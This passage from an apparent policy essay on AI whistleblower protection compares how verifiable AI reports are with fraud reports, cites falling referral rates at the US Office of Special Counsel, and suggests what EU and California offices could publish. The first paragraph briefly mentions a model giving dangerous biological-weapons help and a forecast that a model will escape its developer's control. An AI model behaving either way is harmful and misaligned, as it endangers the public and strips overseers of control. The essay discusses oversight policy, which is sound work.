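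Many reports about AI differ from reports of fraud, so studies of fraud whistleblowers apply to some better than others. They should apply quite well when an employee says that her company skipped a promised test, because an investigator can check that claim about the past with a few emails and a contract. If someone reports that a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, a government laboratory could try to reproduce the result with the same model and prompts. Experts may therefore disagree about how much the help matters, but not much about what the model does. The fraud studies are least useful for a prediction that the next model will escape its developer's control, because nothing can confirm the prediction until it happens.

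This favours the defined list for violations, since those reports are the easiest to verify, but it doesn't follow that the law should protect only what investigators can verify. A forecast is better judged by whether it was reasonable given the evidence available when it was made. A regulator could give old reports to independent experts, without telling them what happened later, and ask how many deserved investigation. That would give researchers studying AI something like the record that fraud researchers already rely on, though with much more disagreement about which reports had merit.

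### Whether authorities act

Protecting whistleblowers does little for the public if nobody acts on their reports, and figures from the US federal workforce are discouraging. Federal employees can report wrongdoing and public dangers to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, which decides whether to refer each report for investigation. It referred 27 of the 2,535 reports it received in 2025, or about 1 per cent, according to the Law Office of Justin Schnitzer's *Federal Whistleblower Oversight Has Functionally Collapsed* (2026). The law office calculates that this rate has fallen by 88 per cent since 2018, which implies that the agency used to refer about 9 per cent. The agency also received 6,572 new complaints of retaliation and other forbidden treatment in 2025.

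The source is a press release, but it uses the agency's own data. A low referral rate could mean that most reports were poor, but their quality is unlikely to have dropped by nearly nine-tenths in seven years. A change in the agency's willingness or capacity to act seems the likelier explanation. An office for AI whistleblowers could likewise have legal powers and receive thousands of reports but do very little with them.

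Nobody can yet make the same calculation for AI. The EU AI Office doesn't appear to have published how many reports it has received, and California's first annual report isn't due until 2027. The count alone would also be easy to misread. Few reports could mean that the companies are safe, that their internal reporting channels work, or that staff are afraid to report, while many could mean either a crisis or a well-known hotline.

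The two offices could make the figures much more informative with little extra work. They could publish, without names, whether each report alleged a violation or only a danger, whether the person had first tried the company's channel, how long the office took to respond, and whether the company changed anything as a result. If they also asked each reporter a year later whether she still had her job, they would learn more about whether protection works than any of the fraud studies can show.
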